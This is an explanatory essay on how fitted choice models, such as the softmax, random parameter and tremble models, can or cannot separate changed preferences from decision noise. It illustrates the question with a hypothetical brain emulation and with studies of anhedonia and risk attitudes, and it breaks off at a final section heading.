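# Telling changed preferences from decision noise in fitted choice models

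## What a fitted choice model measures

A fitted choice model is a statistical description of how one person chooses. A researcher gives the person many choices, records the answers, and looks for the few numbers that make those answers most probable. Some of the numbers describe what the person wants, such as how much they value a dollar for a charity relative to a dollar for themselves. Others describe how reliably the person acts on those wants. Economists and psychologists use such models to measure attitudes to risk, to delay and to other people's welfare.

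The same models can help compare a person's choices with those of a copy of their brain. Suppose a person chooses between $10 for a charity and $4 to keep on each trial of an experiment, and picks the charity 88% of the time. A laboratory then scans the person's brain and builds an emulation from the scan. On the same trials, the emulation picks the charity 73% of the time. A gap of that size could be due to chance over twenty trials, but almost certainly not over several hundred.

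*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a computer model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions but would probably make up an answer about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation should choose as the original did, and for the same reasons, so a drop from 88% to 73% suggests a fault somewhere in the copying. Nobody could retest the original to check, because mapping a brain's wiring at the level of single synapses means fixing the brain after death and cutting it into ultrathin slices. The only choices available for comparison are those recorded beforehand.

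The emulation may have altered motives, which here means giving the charity's money less weight than the person did. Or it may have impaired cognition, so that it gives the money the same weight but misreads amounts, loses track of the question or more often fails to pick the option it judged better. A fitted choice model has a separate number for each possibility.

### Wants, and why a repeated question gets different answers

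An option is anything that the person can pick on a trial: $4 to keep, $10 for the charity, a ticket in a lottery. A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, such that higher numbers go to options the person wants more. A preference parameter, written θ, is a number in that rule which says what the person wants. For the charity task a simple rule would be

U = own dollars + θ × charity's dollars.

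With θ = 0.6, the person values a dollar for the charity at 60 cents. The $10 gift then has a utility of 6 and the $4 has a utility of 4.

This rule alone cannot produce 88%, because a person who always took the option with the higher number would make the same choice on every trial. Woodford (2022) points out in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* that under standard economic theory, choice is perfectly predictable from the options, while people in laboratory experiments choose randomly, with probabilities that shift systematically with the options.

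The classic demonstration is an experiment that the statistician Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, began at Harvard in 1949 to measure the utility of money. Moscati describes the experiment in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. The subjects were ten undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, who each received a dollar to bet with at the start of each session. On each trial, the experimenters showed a hand of poker dice and a sum of money between 2.5 cents and $5.07. A subject could refuse the bet or risk 5 cents by rolling five dice, winning the sum if the roll beat the hand. The experimenters told all the subjects the true odds.

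Mosteller and Nogee offered subjects the same bet many times and, as they had expected, the subjects sometimes took it and sometimes did not. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone had argued in 1927 that a person who repeatedly compares the same two lights will not always call the same one brighter, because of errors of judgment, distraction and changes in sensitivity. Following Thurstone, Mosteller and Nogee counted a subject as indifferent to a bet when he accepted it half the time. The offer at which a person chooses each option half the time is called the indifference point. It is especially useful because it turns inconsistent answers into a measurement of what someone wants.

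They set the utility of no money at 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents at −1. If a subject wins the sum M with probability p and otherwise loses 5 cents, indifference means that p × u(M) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(M) = (1 − p)/p. For a hand that the subject beats about one time in three, the sum at which he accepts the bet half the time must have a utility of about 2. Seven hands with different odds gave seven points on each subject's utility curve.

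The students were mostly averse to risk, while the Guardsmen mostly sought it. One undergraduate chose so erratically that the experimenters could find no utility curve for him, though he may well have had preferences about money. When Mosteller and Nogee used the other subjects' curves to predict choices between more complicated bets, the predictions were in the right general direction but, they wrote, "not so good as might be hoped".

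*Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) bases its method on the Fechner postulate, which states that a person who faces the same choice many times under identical conditions will choose the option with the higher expected utility more than half the time. The postulate does not specify how much more.

### The softmax rule

The usual way to fill the gap is the softmax rule, also known as the logit rule. The probability of choosing A over B is

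P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(U(A) − U(B)))).

The new quantity, λ, is the precision: how strongly a difference in utility governs choice. At λ = 0 every choice is a coin toss. As λ grows, even a small advantage in utility makes the better option nearly certain. (Many authors write the rule with a temperature or noise parameter instead, which is the inverse of the precision. A high temperature means noisy choice.)

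In the charity task the difference in utility is 6 − 4 = 2. With λ = 1 the rule gives 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, which is the original person's rate. To get the emulation's 73%, the product of λ and the utility difference must fall from 2 to 1. That happens if θ drops from 0.6 to 0.5, which lowers the gift's value to 5 and the difference to 1, or if θ stays at 0.6 and λ drops to 0.5.

The indifference point, the sum the person could keep at which they are equally likely to keep or give, separates these two cases. It is $6 at θ = 0.6 and $5 at θ = 0.5. Halving the precision at θ = 0.6 leaves it at $6 and only makes the change from mostly giving to mostly keeping more gradual. So in this example, altered motives would move the indifference point, and impaired cognition would flatten the curve around it. This separation depends on the assumption that a dollar of one's own is always worth 1. If all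 utilities could shrink together, the choices would look just as they do when precision falls.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, express the softmax rule in another form, in which the noise is a random error added to the utility of each option. The person picks the option with the highest total, and if the errors follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type I extreme value distribution), the softmax probabilities result. Their example is a choice among QR codes, each of which pays one euro for every black square in it. Everyone prefers more euros, but someone with only a few seconds might check four of a code's 441 squares and guess from those, and so might pick differently on another occasion. With unlimited time, the same person would count the squares and always take the best code, so their precision would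 change but their preference for more euros would not.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat utility as a stable trait and let the noise vary with the conditions of the experiment. That seems reasonable for a person who is merely short of time. Applying it to an emulation would assume the answer, since a copying error could disturb either the utility or the noise. The softmax rule also places all the noise at the last step, where the person compares values already worked out correctly. Woodford contrasts this with noise that enters earlier, while the person is still taking in the amounts and the odds.

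### A worked choice under risk

Much of the evidence concerns risk, where the most common utility function has constant relative risk aversion:

U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r).

Here x is a sum of money and r is the preference parameter, the θ of this model. At r = 0 utility is simply the money, and the person cares only about the average payoff. Larger values of r mean stronger aversion to risk. (At r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the natural logarithm of x takes its place.)

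Suppose a person with r = 0.5 and λ = 1 chooses between $36 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. At r = 0.5, the utility of x dollars is twice the square root of x, so $36 has a utility of 12 and $100 has a utility of 20. The gamble therefore has an expected utility of 10. The difference is 2, so the softmax rule gives the person an 88% chance of choosing the sure money, although the gamble pays $50 on average. The indifference point is $25, the sure sum with a utility of 10.

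| Sure amount | Its utility | Advantage over the gamble | Chance of taking it, λ = 1 | Chance of taking it, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 6 | −4 | 2% | 12% |
| $16 | 8 | −2 | 12% | 27% |
| $25 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| $36 | 12 | 2 | 88% | 73% |
| $49 | 14 | 4 | 98% | 88% |

### Fitting the model by maximum likelihood

The standard way to estimate r and λ from a list of a person's choices is maximum likelihood. For any candidate pair of values, the model assigns a probability to each choice the person made. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole list, and the estimate is the pair with the highest likelihood. In practice, a computer searches for the pair with the highest sum of log probabilities, because the product of several hundred probabilities is too small to compute with easily.

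In a made-up example, a person chooses between a 50% chance of $100 and a sure $16, $25 or $36, facing each sure amount ten times. The person takes the sure money once at $16, five times at $25 and nine times at $36.

- With r = 0.5 and λ = 1, the log-likelihood is −13.5.
- With r = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, it is −15.2. This pair expects more stray choices at $16 and $36 than the person made.
- With r = 0.39 and λ = 1, it is −19.9, mostly because a person with so little aversion to risk should have taken the sure $25 about one time in eight, and this one took it half the time.

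The best pair is r = 0.5 and λ = 1.10. It reproduces the three observed rates of 10%, 50% and 90% exactly, so no other pair can fit better. The top two entries in the list are close, though. The thirty choices are only about six times more probable under a precision of 1 than under a precision of 0.5, so thirty answers would be weak evidence that an emulation's precision had fallen by half.

The spread of offers matters as much as their number. If every trial had offered $36, the data would be a single percentage, and many pairs of r and λ would fit it equally well. The charity experiment has this problem because it repeats a single offer, and anyone comparing a person with an emulation would need to vary the amounts before the scan. The fit also leaves out response times, which carry additional information.

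### What laboratories have emulated so far

No one has emulated a human brain, and models of much smaller brains still fall well short of copies. Zanichelli and colleagues found meaningful progress only in small organisms: simulations of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce some basic behaviours, and models of the whole fruit-fly brain predict neural responses involved in feeding and grooming. The largest volume of human tissue mapped at the level of synapses was about one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a simulated fly body partly controlled by a model of about 140,000 fly neurons. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the model largely lacks learning and internal states such as hunger, so it lacks even the simplest things one might call a fly's motives. The company's head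 of engineering conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it is not a full copy of a fly. After a newer wiring diagram, of the male fly, set off a wave of online demonstrations, Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". The most recent plan for humans is at Stanford, where a team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), published on 2 November. Imaging of that kind cannot resolve single neurons, so the result would be closer to a simulation than to an emulation in the sense used here.

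The evidence on whether fitted models can tell changed preferences from decision noise therefore has to come from living people whose brains or circumstances changed. Researchers have given choice tasks to people holding digits in memory, people with depression, older adults and patients with brain damage. Some of each group's choices differ from those of a comparison group, or from the same people's choices under easier conditions, and the researcher has to decide between the explanations that the emulation's 73% left open. Unlike the person in the opening case, many of these people can answer more questions later.

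## Why choices alone cannot separate weaker motives from noisier choice

The original person's 88% and the emulation's 73% had two distinct explanations only because the utility function fixed the value of a dollar of one's own at 1. Nothing in anyone's choices supports that convention. It does no harm when the question is how one person trades a charity's money against their own. In a comparison, though, it assumes that the emulation wants money for itself exactly as much as the person did. To drop the assumption, give each kind of money its own weight:

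U = a × own dollars + b × charity's dollars.

In the softmax rule, λ appears only in λ(U(A) − U(B)). When multiplied out, this expression contains the products λa and λb, but never λ, a or b alone. If λ doubles while a and b halve, both products stay the same, and so does the probability of every choice on every possible offer. More trials would not help, because both sets of parameter values make the same predictions.

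Suppose that for the original person, precision times weight is 0.8 for a dollar to oneself and 0.4 for a dollar to the charity. The person chooses between $10 for themselves and $25 for the charity. The options come to 8 and 10, a difference of 2, so the person gives 88% of the time. For the emulation, the products are 0.4 and 0.2, so the options come to 4 and 5, and it gives 73% of the time. The emulation might have the same precision as the person but care half as much about money, whoever gets it, which would be a change in motives. Or it might care as much as the person did but have half the precision, and so twice the noise, which would be a fault in cognition. Both explanations predict the same choices.

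Suppose the emulation's products are 0.8 and 0.2. The options then come to 8 and 5, so it gives only 5% of the time. A change in precision alone cannot explain the difference from the original person, because it would multiply both products by the same number, and these two have changed by different factors. The emulation values a dollar for the charity at 25 cents of its own, where the person valued it at 50 cents.

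| Precision × weight (own, charity) | Gives $15 | Gives $20 | Gives $25 | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | 12% | 50% | 88% | $20 |
| 0.4, 0.2 | 27% | 50% | 73% | $20 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1% | 2% | 5% | $40 |

*Chance of giving each sum to the charity instead of keeping $10.*

A parameter is identified if no other value would give the same choice probabilities. The two products are identified, and so are their ratio and the indifference point, but the overall strength of motivation is not. A change in the ratio also doesn't show which weight changed. The preferences of the emulation with products of 0.8 and 0.2 have changed. It may care half as much about the charity, or it may care as much about the charity as before, twice as much about itself, and choose with half the precision.

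The same holds for choices under risk. Choices identify the risk-aversion parameter r, but r stays the same if all money matters half as much to a person. The fitted precision λ even depends on the units of the payoffs. With r = 0.5, stating the payoffs in cents makes every utility ten times larger, so λ drops to a tenth although the person has not changed.

A severely apathetic person seems to want most things less, which is different from wanting them as much as ever and choosing carelessly. On the standard view in economics, this difference does not exist, because utilities only represent a person's choices, and multiplying them all by the same number represents the same person. A researcher could try to detect the loss of motivation by asking how much effort the person will make for $10. That works only if the wish to avoid effort is as strong as before. If it has weakened in the same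 proportion as the wish for money, the person will make the same trade as before, only less reliably. The softmax rule is one instance of a general theorem on inferring preferences from behaviour, and diffusion models, which also predict response times, have their own scaling problem.

### Comparing two sets of choices

Marketing and transport researchers ran into this problem when they compared consumers from different surveys. A fitted choice model estimates only the product of each preference weight and a scale factor, which is smaller when choices are noisier. A group that chooses more erratically therefore appears to care less about price, quality and everything else. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test that allows for differences in scale before comparing preferences.

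The test first checks whether the groups' weights could differ only in scale. The researcher fits the model to each group separately, then to both groups together with one set of weights and one extra number that multiplies all the weights for one group. If the joint fit is much worse, the groups' preferences differ. If it is not, the researcher removes the extra number in a second step and checks whether the fit gets worse. Each step uses twice the difference in log-likelihood, which in this example should exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time if the simpler model is true.

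Suppose the original person and the emulation each face the offers of $15, $20 and $25 a hundred times, against $10 to keep. The person gives 12, 50 and 88 times, and the emulation gives 27, 50 and 73 times. The separate fits have log-likelihoods of −142.7 and −186.0, a total of −328.7. The joint fit with a free scale also reaches −328.7, because both sets of choices have an indifference point of $20, so the test shows no difference in preferences. Without the free scale, the joint fit drops to −336.0. Twice this drop is 14.6, so the scale differs. If the emulation had given 1, 2 and 5 times, the statistic for the preference test would have exceeded 100.

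Without this test, a researcher who saw that both of the emulation's fitted weights were half the person's might report that it cared less about itself and less about the charity. The test supports only the safer conclusion that the weights differ in scale, and it does not explain what that difference reflects.

When all of a consumer's fitted weights are smaller, many researchers attribute this to noisier choice. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, which compares several choice models on ten datasets, describes an argument that consumers differ mostly by a "pure scale effect", in which all of a consumer's weights rise or fall together, and concludes from this that some consumers choose more randomly. The same data would also be consistent with all consumers choosing equally carefully and some caring less about the product.

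### Whether the scale measures error

Hutchinson, Zauberman and Meyer (2009), in *On the Interpretation of Temporal Inflation Parameters in Stochastic Models of Judgment*, make this objection to a study by Salisbury and Feinberg, who asked people to choose snacks to eat immediately or a week or two later. Choices for later looked noisier, and Salisbury and Feinberg attributed this to people's uncertainty about what they would enjoy in future.

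Hutchinson and colleagues wrote the explanation as a formula and set a rival beside it. In Salisbury and Feinberg's model, the delay multiplies the random error by some factor σ:

U = V + σ × error.

In the rival model, the delay divides the value of the snack by the same factor and leaves the error alone:

U = V/σ + error.

In both models, the probability of choosing one snack over another depends on the difference in value divided by σ. Shrinking that difference has the same effect as raising σ by the same factor, so the two models predict identical choices. The weaker-motives model is also the standard economic account of delay, in which people discount a future pleasure more the longer they have to wait. Someone who cares less about next week's snacks will choose among them as if less sure which they liked.

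The two models make different predictions about ratings. If delay adds error, people's ratings of how much they prefer one product to another should scatter more when the products are for later. Salisbury and Feinberg's estimates implied about twice as much scatter. Hutchinson and colleagues collected sixteen comparisons from earlier experiments and found ratios of later to sooner scatter between 0.60 and 1.21, most close to 1. In one experiment, people rated two brands of popcorn for a party either the next night or six months away. The average rating moved from 37.8 to 43.6 on a 100-point scale, while the standard deviation barely changed, from 18.6 to 19.1.

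This counts against extra noise, but it does not support uniform discounting either. Both would only change the scale, which pulls choices toward an even split. In several of the experiments choices moved away from an even split, which suggests that delay changed the relative weights of the products' features. The evidence also depends on two assumptions that Hutchinson and colleagues state: that people evaluate products the same way when rating as when choosing, and that delay does not change how much people differ from one another. The scatter came from many people who each rated once, so it mixes individual noise with differences in taste.

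Ratings could still help separate weaker motives from noisier choice in an emulation. If the original person had rated the offers many times before the scan, a researcher could check whether the emulation's ratings had become more scattered or only closer to neutral. That would work only if the copying had not changed how the emulation used the rating scale.

### Reward learning in depression

The difference between weaker motives and noisier choice matters for treating depression. One of the main symptoms is anhedonia, a reduced ability to take pleasure or interest in things. People with anhedonia tend to respond less to rewards in experiments. To find out which part of the response is weaker, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, reanalysed six datasets in which 313 people completed 392 sessions of the same task.

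On each trial, a face without a mouth appeared on a screen. A mouth either 13 or 11.5 millimetres long then flashed for a tenth of a second, and the participant pressed one key for long and another for short. The computer rewarded 75% of correct answers for one mouth, called the rich one, and 30% for the other, the lean one. Participants were not told about the difference. Over 300 trials, healthy people usually come to favour the key for the rich mouth when they are unsure what they saw, and the size of this tendency is called the response bias.

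The six datasets compared:

- healthy volunteers with high and low scores on a depression questionnaire (57 people)
- patients in an episode of major depression and matched controls (23 and 25)
- healthy people with and without a past depression (85)
- outpatients with bipolar disorder whose mood was stable (19), set against the same 25 controls
- healthy volunteers who took either a placebo or a low dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors (24)
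- healthy volunteers with and without the threat of an electric shock, which never came (80)

The model assumes that a participant keeps a running expectation, Q, of what each key will bring, and corrects it after every press:

new Q = Q + ε(ρr − Q).

Here r is 1 if a reward came and 0 if it did not. The reward sensitivity ρ is how much a reward is worth to the participant, and the learning rate ε sets how far each outcome moves the expectation Q. If ρ is 2 and pressing a key brings a reward three times in four, Q settles around 1.5. Halving ρ lowers that level to about 0.75, while halving ε leaves it at 1.5 but makes Q approach it more slowly. Over a few hundred trials either change looks like a weaker response bias, which is why Huys and colleagues pooled so many sessions.

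Participants also had instructions to follow, so the model adds an instruction weight, γ, to the expected reward of the key that is correct for the mouth on the screen. A softmax rule then turns these values into choice probabilities. The best-fitting version allowed for participants' uncertainty about which mouth they had seen by mixing the expected rewards for both mouths. The mixture averaged close to half and half, so participants had mostly learned which key was rewarded, regardless of the mouth.

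Among the 255 people with complete questionnaires, those with more anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity, ρ (p = 0.005 after correction for multiple tests). Learning rates, ε, showed no such relation. For patients with major depression, the data favoured a group difference in reward sensitivity over one in learning rate by a factor of more than 20. The same held when Huys and colleagues compared the fifth of participants who had the most anhedonia with the fifth who had the least. Pramipexole instead mainly lowered the learning rate, which fits the theory that bursts of dopamine carry the error signal for learning. For the threat of shock, the data favoured neither parameter.

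These factors compare one kind of group difference with another. When Huys and colleagues compared each kind with a model in which the groups did not differ, no factor exceeded 3, which is weak evidence of a difference. They reply that their method may penalise extra parameters too heavily and that they were asking which parameter changes, not whether one does. The group comparison therefore shows that depression affects ρ more than ε if it affects either. The link with anhedonia scores is better evidence that depression affects ρ at all. The pramipexole result comes from 24 people.

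### Could lower reward sensitivity be noise?

Many learning models multiply everything that enters the softmax rule by a precision, usually written β. The model used by Huys and colleagues has no separate precision parameter, and they point out that β can replace its reward sensitivity, ρ, exactly. Someone who values a reward less and someone who acts less reliably on the same value would show the same bias toward the rich key. Huys and colleagues therefore conclude that the task cannot distinguish the two.

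The instruction weight, γ, might separate the two explanations better. It passes through the same softmax rule as ρ, so extra noise at that last step would shrink both, whereas a loss of interest in the reward alone would shrink only ρ. In a made-up case, γ is 2 and the participant has learned to expect 1 more from the rich key than from the lean key.

| Case | γ | Learned advantage of the rich key | Correct, rich mouth | Correct, lean mouth | Correct overall | Response bias |
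|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 1 |
| Reward sensitivity halved | 2 | 0.5 | 92% | 82% | 87% | 0.5 |
| Noise doubled | 1 | 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 72% | 0.5 |

Weaker motives and noisier choice both halve the response bias, so bias alone cannot separate them. But they move accuracy in opposite directions. A participant who cares less about the reward makes fewer mistakes on the lean mouth, because they are less drawn to the rich key, while a noisier participant makes more mistakes on both mouths.

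Huys and colleagues found that γ correlated with accuracy across sessions (r = 0.93), and they argue that it absorbs lapses unrelated to reward. This is a reason to take the result for ρ seriously. But their group comparisons allow either ρ or ε to differ and assume that γ has the same distribution in both groups. The comparisons do not establish whether γ was also lower in depressed patients, as it would be if noise had risen generally.

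Comparing γ between the groups would narrow the question but not settle it. If γ were equal, general noise could not explain the lower ρ, but patchy memory for which key had paid still could. If the patients' γ were lower, they might be choosing more noisily, seeing the mouth less clearly, or caring less about both the money and getting the answer right. Choices in this task cannot distinguish that general loss of motivation from noise.

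Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, attribute to noisier choice what Huys and colleagues attributed to weaker motives. They cite the analysis by Huys and colleagues as the clearest evidence that value and temperature (the inverse of precision) trade off against each other, and describe it as having found a higher temperature in anhedonia, so that anhedonia "led to noisier, more variable choices". This is a reinterpretation, since the model had no temperature to estimate, but it is as consistent with the mathematics as the original interpretation.

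Robinson and Chase simulated 10,000 people choosing a hundred times between a sure $0.50 and an even chance of $1. When the temperature was low, the simulated people's attitudes to risk showed clearly in their choices. When it was high, everyone took the gamble about half the time, whatever their attitude. So a group of patients who choose noisily could appear to have lost a taste for risk that healthy people show. Robinson and Chase also describe the reverse confusion, in which someone who finds neither option attractive answers almost at random, so their fitted temperature is high.

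They conclude that anhedonia plausibly raises temperature, but acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Of the studies they reviewed, some found more variable choice in depression, two found no difference, and one found less variable choice. They add that a high temperature may result from a strategy that the model leaves out, such as repeating a choice that was just rewarded and switching after one that was not.

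### Studies since then

Later studies disagree, partly over terminology. Sahni, Frey and McCabe (2025), in *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning*, tested 155 people aged 16 to 25. The participants learned which of two shapes more often led to a picture of a puppy instead of an adult dog, and in another block, which shape more often led to less button-pressing. The best-fitting model had a learning rate and a temperature but no reward sensitivity. Temperature rose with anhedonia in both blocks, but the correlations were about 0.16 and were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Sahni and colleagues interpret the result as a failure to exploit the better option. They cite Huys and colleagues for lower reward sensitivity in their introduction and for more variable choices in their discussion.

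*Neurocomputational training to boost reward learning and sensitivity in anhedonic individuals*, a small trial, treats precision as motivation and calls it a "reward maximization parameter". Real training raised participants' fitted precision by 1.13 on average, and sham training raised it by 0.23. The model has a separate parameter for decision noise, which the training did not significantly change. Participants may still have become more consistent, because the model multiplies precision by value, and that product can rise either when people value rewards more or when they choose more consistently.

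The direction of the effect also varies. Brown, Zhu and colleagues studied 69 people with depression and 32 without in *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* (2021). Among those with depression, greater anhedonia was associated with a lower learning rate and a higher sensitivity to outcomes. This is nearly the reverse of the 2013 finding, and it disappeared when the analysis included people without depression. In the 2013 data, estimates of sensitivity and learning rate tended to move in opposite directions, partly because each can compensate for the other. A fit that attributes the deficit to one may therefore overstate the other. Brown and colleagues report checks in which their model could estimate the two independently.

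*Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest null result. The researchers screened 1,000 people online and selected 111 with marked anhedonia and 95 with almost none. On each of 200 trials, participants picked one of three options, each with its own drifting chances of winning and losing a token. The main model had separate learning rates and sensitivities for reward and punishment. For all four parameters, the data favoured no difference between the groups by factors of 3.4 to 6.0, which is moderate evidence. The result held when the researchers added a lapse parameter to account for occasional random choices.

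Ramaswamy and colleagues say that their model separates the valuing of rewards from decision noise. But the main model has no temperature, so its sensitivities are products of value and precision, as in the other models, and a fixed lapse rate is not the same as low precision. The ratio of reward sensitivity to punishment sensitivity is still informative, because general noise would shrink both without changing it. Average reward sensitivity was 1.45 times average punishment sensitivity in the anhedonic group and 1.42 times in the other. The groups did not differ noticeably in the overall size of their sensitivities or in the balance between reward and punishment, though the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and it recruited people by questionnaire, not by diagnosis.

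A few designs do yield a changed ratio. In *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* (2025), people accepted or rejected offers of a reward for effort. The model had a weight for reward, a weight for effort and a general tendency to accept. Patients with both Parkinson's disease and depression had a markedly lower reward weight than healthy people or people with only one of the conditions. The other two parameters did not differ significantly between groups. General noise would have shrunk all three, so it explains the result poorly, unless the study was too small to detect shrinkage in the other two. The patients needed a larger reward to accept the same effort, which is a change in preference, but they may not have lost interest in reward. Patients who wanted the reward as much as ever would have chosen in the same way if they had become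 noisier and, to the same degree, more averse to effort and readier to accept any offer.

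## Whether the error lies in the evaluation or in the preference itself

The softmax rule treats a person's preferences as fixed and puts all the randomness into the comparison of options. But the person who gave to the charity 88% of the time may have compared the options correctly on every trial. Their generosity may have varied between trials, and they may have kept the $4 only when they felt least generous. An emulation that gives 73% of the time might then be as generous on average as the person and compare options just as accurately, but vary more in its generosity from trial to trial.

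Researchers have built models around three places where randomness could enter a choice:

- In a random utility model, such as the softmax rule, θ stays fixed and each option's utility carries a random error.
- In a random parameter model, the person evaluates the options without error, but θ itself varies from choice to choice. The person takes whichever option is better under the θ of the moment.
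- In a tremble model, θ is fixed and the evaluation is exact, but the person occasionally slips and takes the worse option. A slip has the same probability whatever is at stake.

In the charity task, giving $10 beats keeping $4 whenever θ is above 0.4. Suppose θ varies around an average of 0.6 and follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. The random parameter model then gives

P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(0.6 − 0.4))).

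The new parameter κ, or steadiness, measures how closely θ stays to its average. With κ = 10 the probability is 88%, because θ drops below 0.4 on 12% of trials. A softmax rule with λ = 1 and a tremble model with a 12% chance of a slip also give 88%. The three models predict different probabilities for other offers.

| Choice | Random utility | Random parameter | Tremble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $10 or keep $5.50 | 62% | 62% | 88% |
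| Give $10 or keep $4 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Give $10 or keep $1 | 99% | 99% | 88% |
| Give $20 or keep $8 | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| Keep $6 or keep $4 | 88% | 100% | 88% |

*Chance of taking the option named first.*

The tremble model is easy to tell from the others because it predicts as many mistakes on an easy choice as on a close one. The random utility and random parameter models make identical predictions as long as the gift is $10. If K is the sum the person could keep, the random utility model's softmax rule depends on λ(10θ − K) and the random parameter model on κ(θ − K/10), which are equal when κ = 10λ. Varying K therefore cannot separate the two models, however many trials the experiment has.

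Doubling both sums separates the two explanations. If the error is in the utilities, doubling the difference in utility makes random errors matter less. If the preference itself varies, the person still prefers to give whenever θ is above 0.4, which happens as often as before. The last row, where one option is more money, also separates them, because an error in the utilities can make someone choose $4 over $6 but varying generosity cannot. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) reports that models with only response error predict far more of these mistakes than researchers usually see, while models with only varying preferences predict none, though people do make some.

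The random parameter model also avoids the confusion between weaker motives and noisier choice, but only by assumption. Its predictions depend on which option has the higher utility, not on how much higher, so they stay the same if a person cares half as much about all money.

### A gamble that grows more attractive to cautious people

For risk attitudes, the choice between the two models can change the estimated preference as well as the description of the noise. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) gives the example of choosing between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1, or $6.90 on average. Under constant relative risk aversion, a person with a coefficient r of about 0.19 is indifferent between the two, a less risk-averse person prefers the gamble, and a more risk-averse person prefers the $5.

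A more cautious person should take the gamble less often, but under the softmax rule the probability of gambling falls only until r reaches 0.75, then rises again.

| r | Utility of the gamble minus utility of $5 | Chance of gambling, random utility (λ = 1) | Chance of gambling, random parameter (κ = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% | 61% |
| 0.185 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | −0.93 | 28% | 37% |
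| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% | 20% |
| 1.5 | −0.93 | 28% | 4% |
| 3 | −0.43 | 39% | under 1% |

This happens because r changes the scale of the utility function as well as its shape. At r = 0, $5 has 4 units more utility than $1. At r = 1.5 the gap is 1.1, and at r = 3 it is 0.48. If λ stays at 1, the random errors stay the same size while the differences between options shrink, so a very cautious person's choice probabilities move towards 50/50.

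Two people with r = 0.4 and r = 1.5 would both take this gamble 28% of the time, so a researcher who knew λ and had only this offer could not tell them apart. The model makes refusal most likely at r = 0.75 and less likely above it, so even a person who refuses the gamble every time gets an estimate of 0.75. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that every such random utility model has a turning point like this for every pair of gambles in which cautious people prefer one and bolder people the other. In this example, raising all the payoffs lowers the turning point from 0.75 towards 0.19.

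The random parameter model has no turning point, because a higher average r always makes the r drawn for a given choice more likely to exceed 0.19.

Apesteguia and Ballester show that a random utility model avoids this problem if the difference in utility between the options always moves in one direction as the parameter rises. The simple rule for the charity task meets this condition, because 10θ − 4 rises steadily with θ. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend caution with more complicated rules for how people weigh their own money against someone else's.

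### The same choices under both models

To see how much this matters in practice, Apesteguia and Ballester fitted both models to 7,928 choices between pairs of gambles, which Steffen Andersen and colleagues had collected from a representative sample of 253 Danish adults. In one pair, for example, the first gamble gave equal chances of 4,500 and 50 kroner, and the second gave equal chances of 2,500 and 1,000. The turning point for that pair is r = 0.49, an ordinary level of risk aversion. Both models included a small tremble because in a few cases participants chose a gamble that was worse in every respect.

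| Participants | r, random utility | r, random parameter | λ, random utility | κ, random parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.275 | 2.50 |
| Most risk-averse half | 1.03 | 1.23 | 4.6 | 2.79 |
| Most risk-averse fifth | 1.46 | 1.87 | 129 | 2.68 |

The random utility model gave lower estimates of risk aversion throughout, and the gap was wider for more risk-averse people, as the theory predicts. For time preferences, the two models gave nearly identical discount rates of 0.27 and 0.26, because the turning point for the sums and dates in this experiment was an implausibly high 425% a year.

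The precision estimates are at least as troubling for comparing a person with an emulation. Going by λ alone, the most risk-averse fifth chose about 470 times as precisely as the participants as a whole. But at r = 1.46, sums in the thousands of kroner differ so little in utility that the model can only explain consistent choices with an enormous λ. The standard error of the estimate is also almost as large as the estimate itself. Under the random parameter model, the steadiness κ hardly differed between groups. So if a copying error changed only an emulation's risk aversion, the fitted λ could change too, and it would seem that both the emulation's motives and its cognition had changed.

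Assuming that everyone has the same precision does not solve this. When Apesteguia and Ballester fixed λ at its whole-sample value, the estimated risk aversion of the most cautious fifth dropped to 0.71. The estimate from the random parameter model, with κ fixed in the same way, was 1.92.

### Replies in defence of random utility

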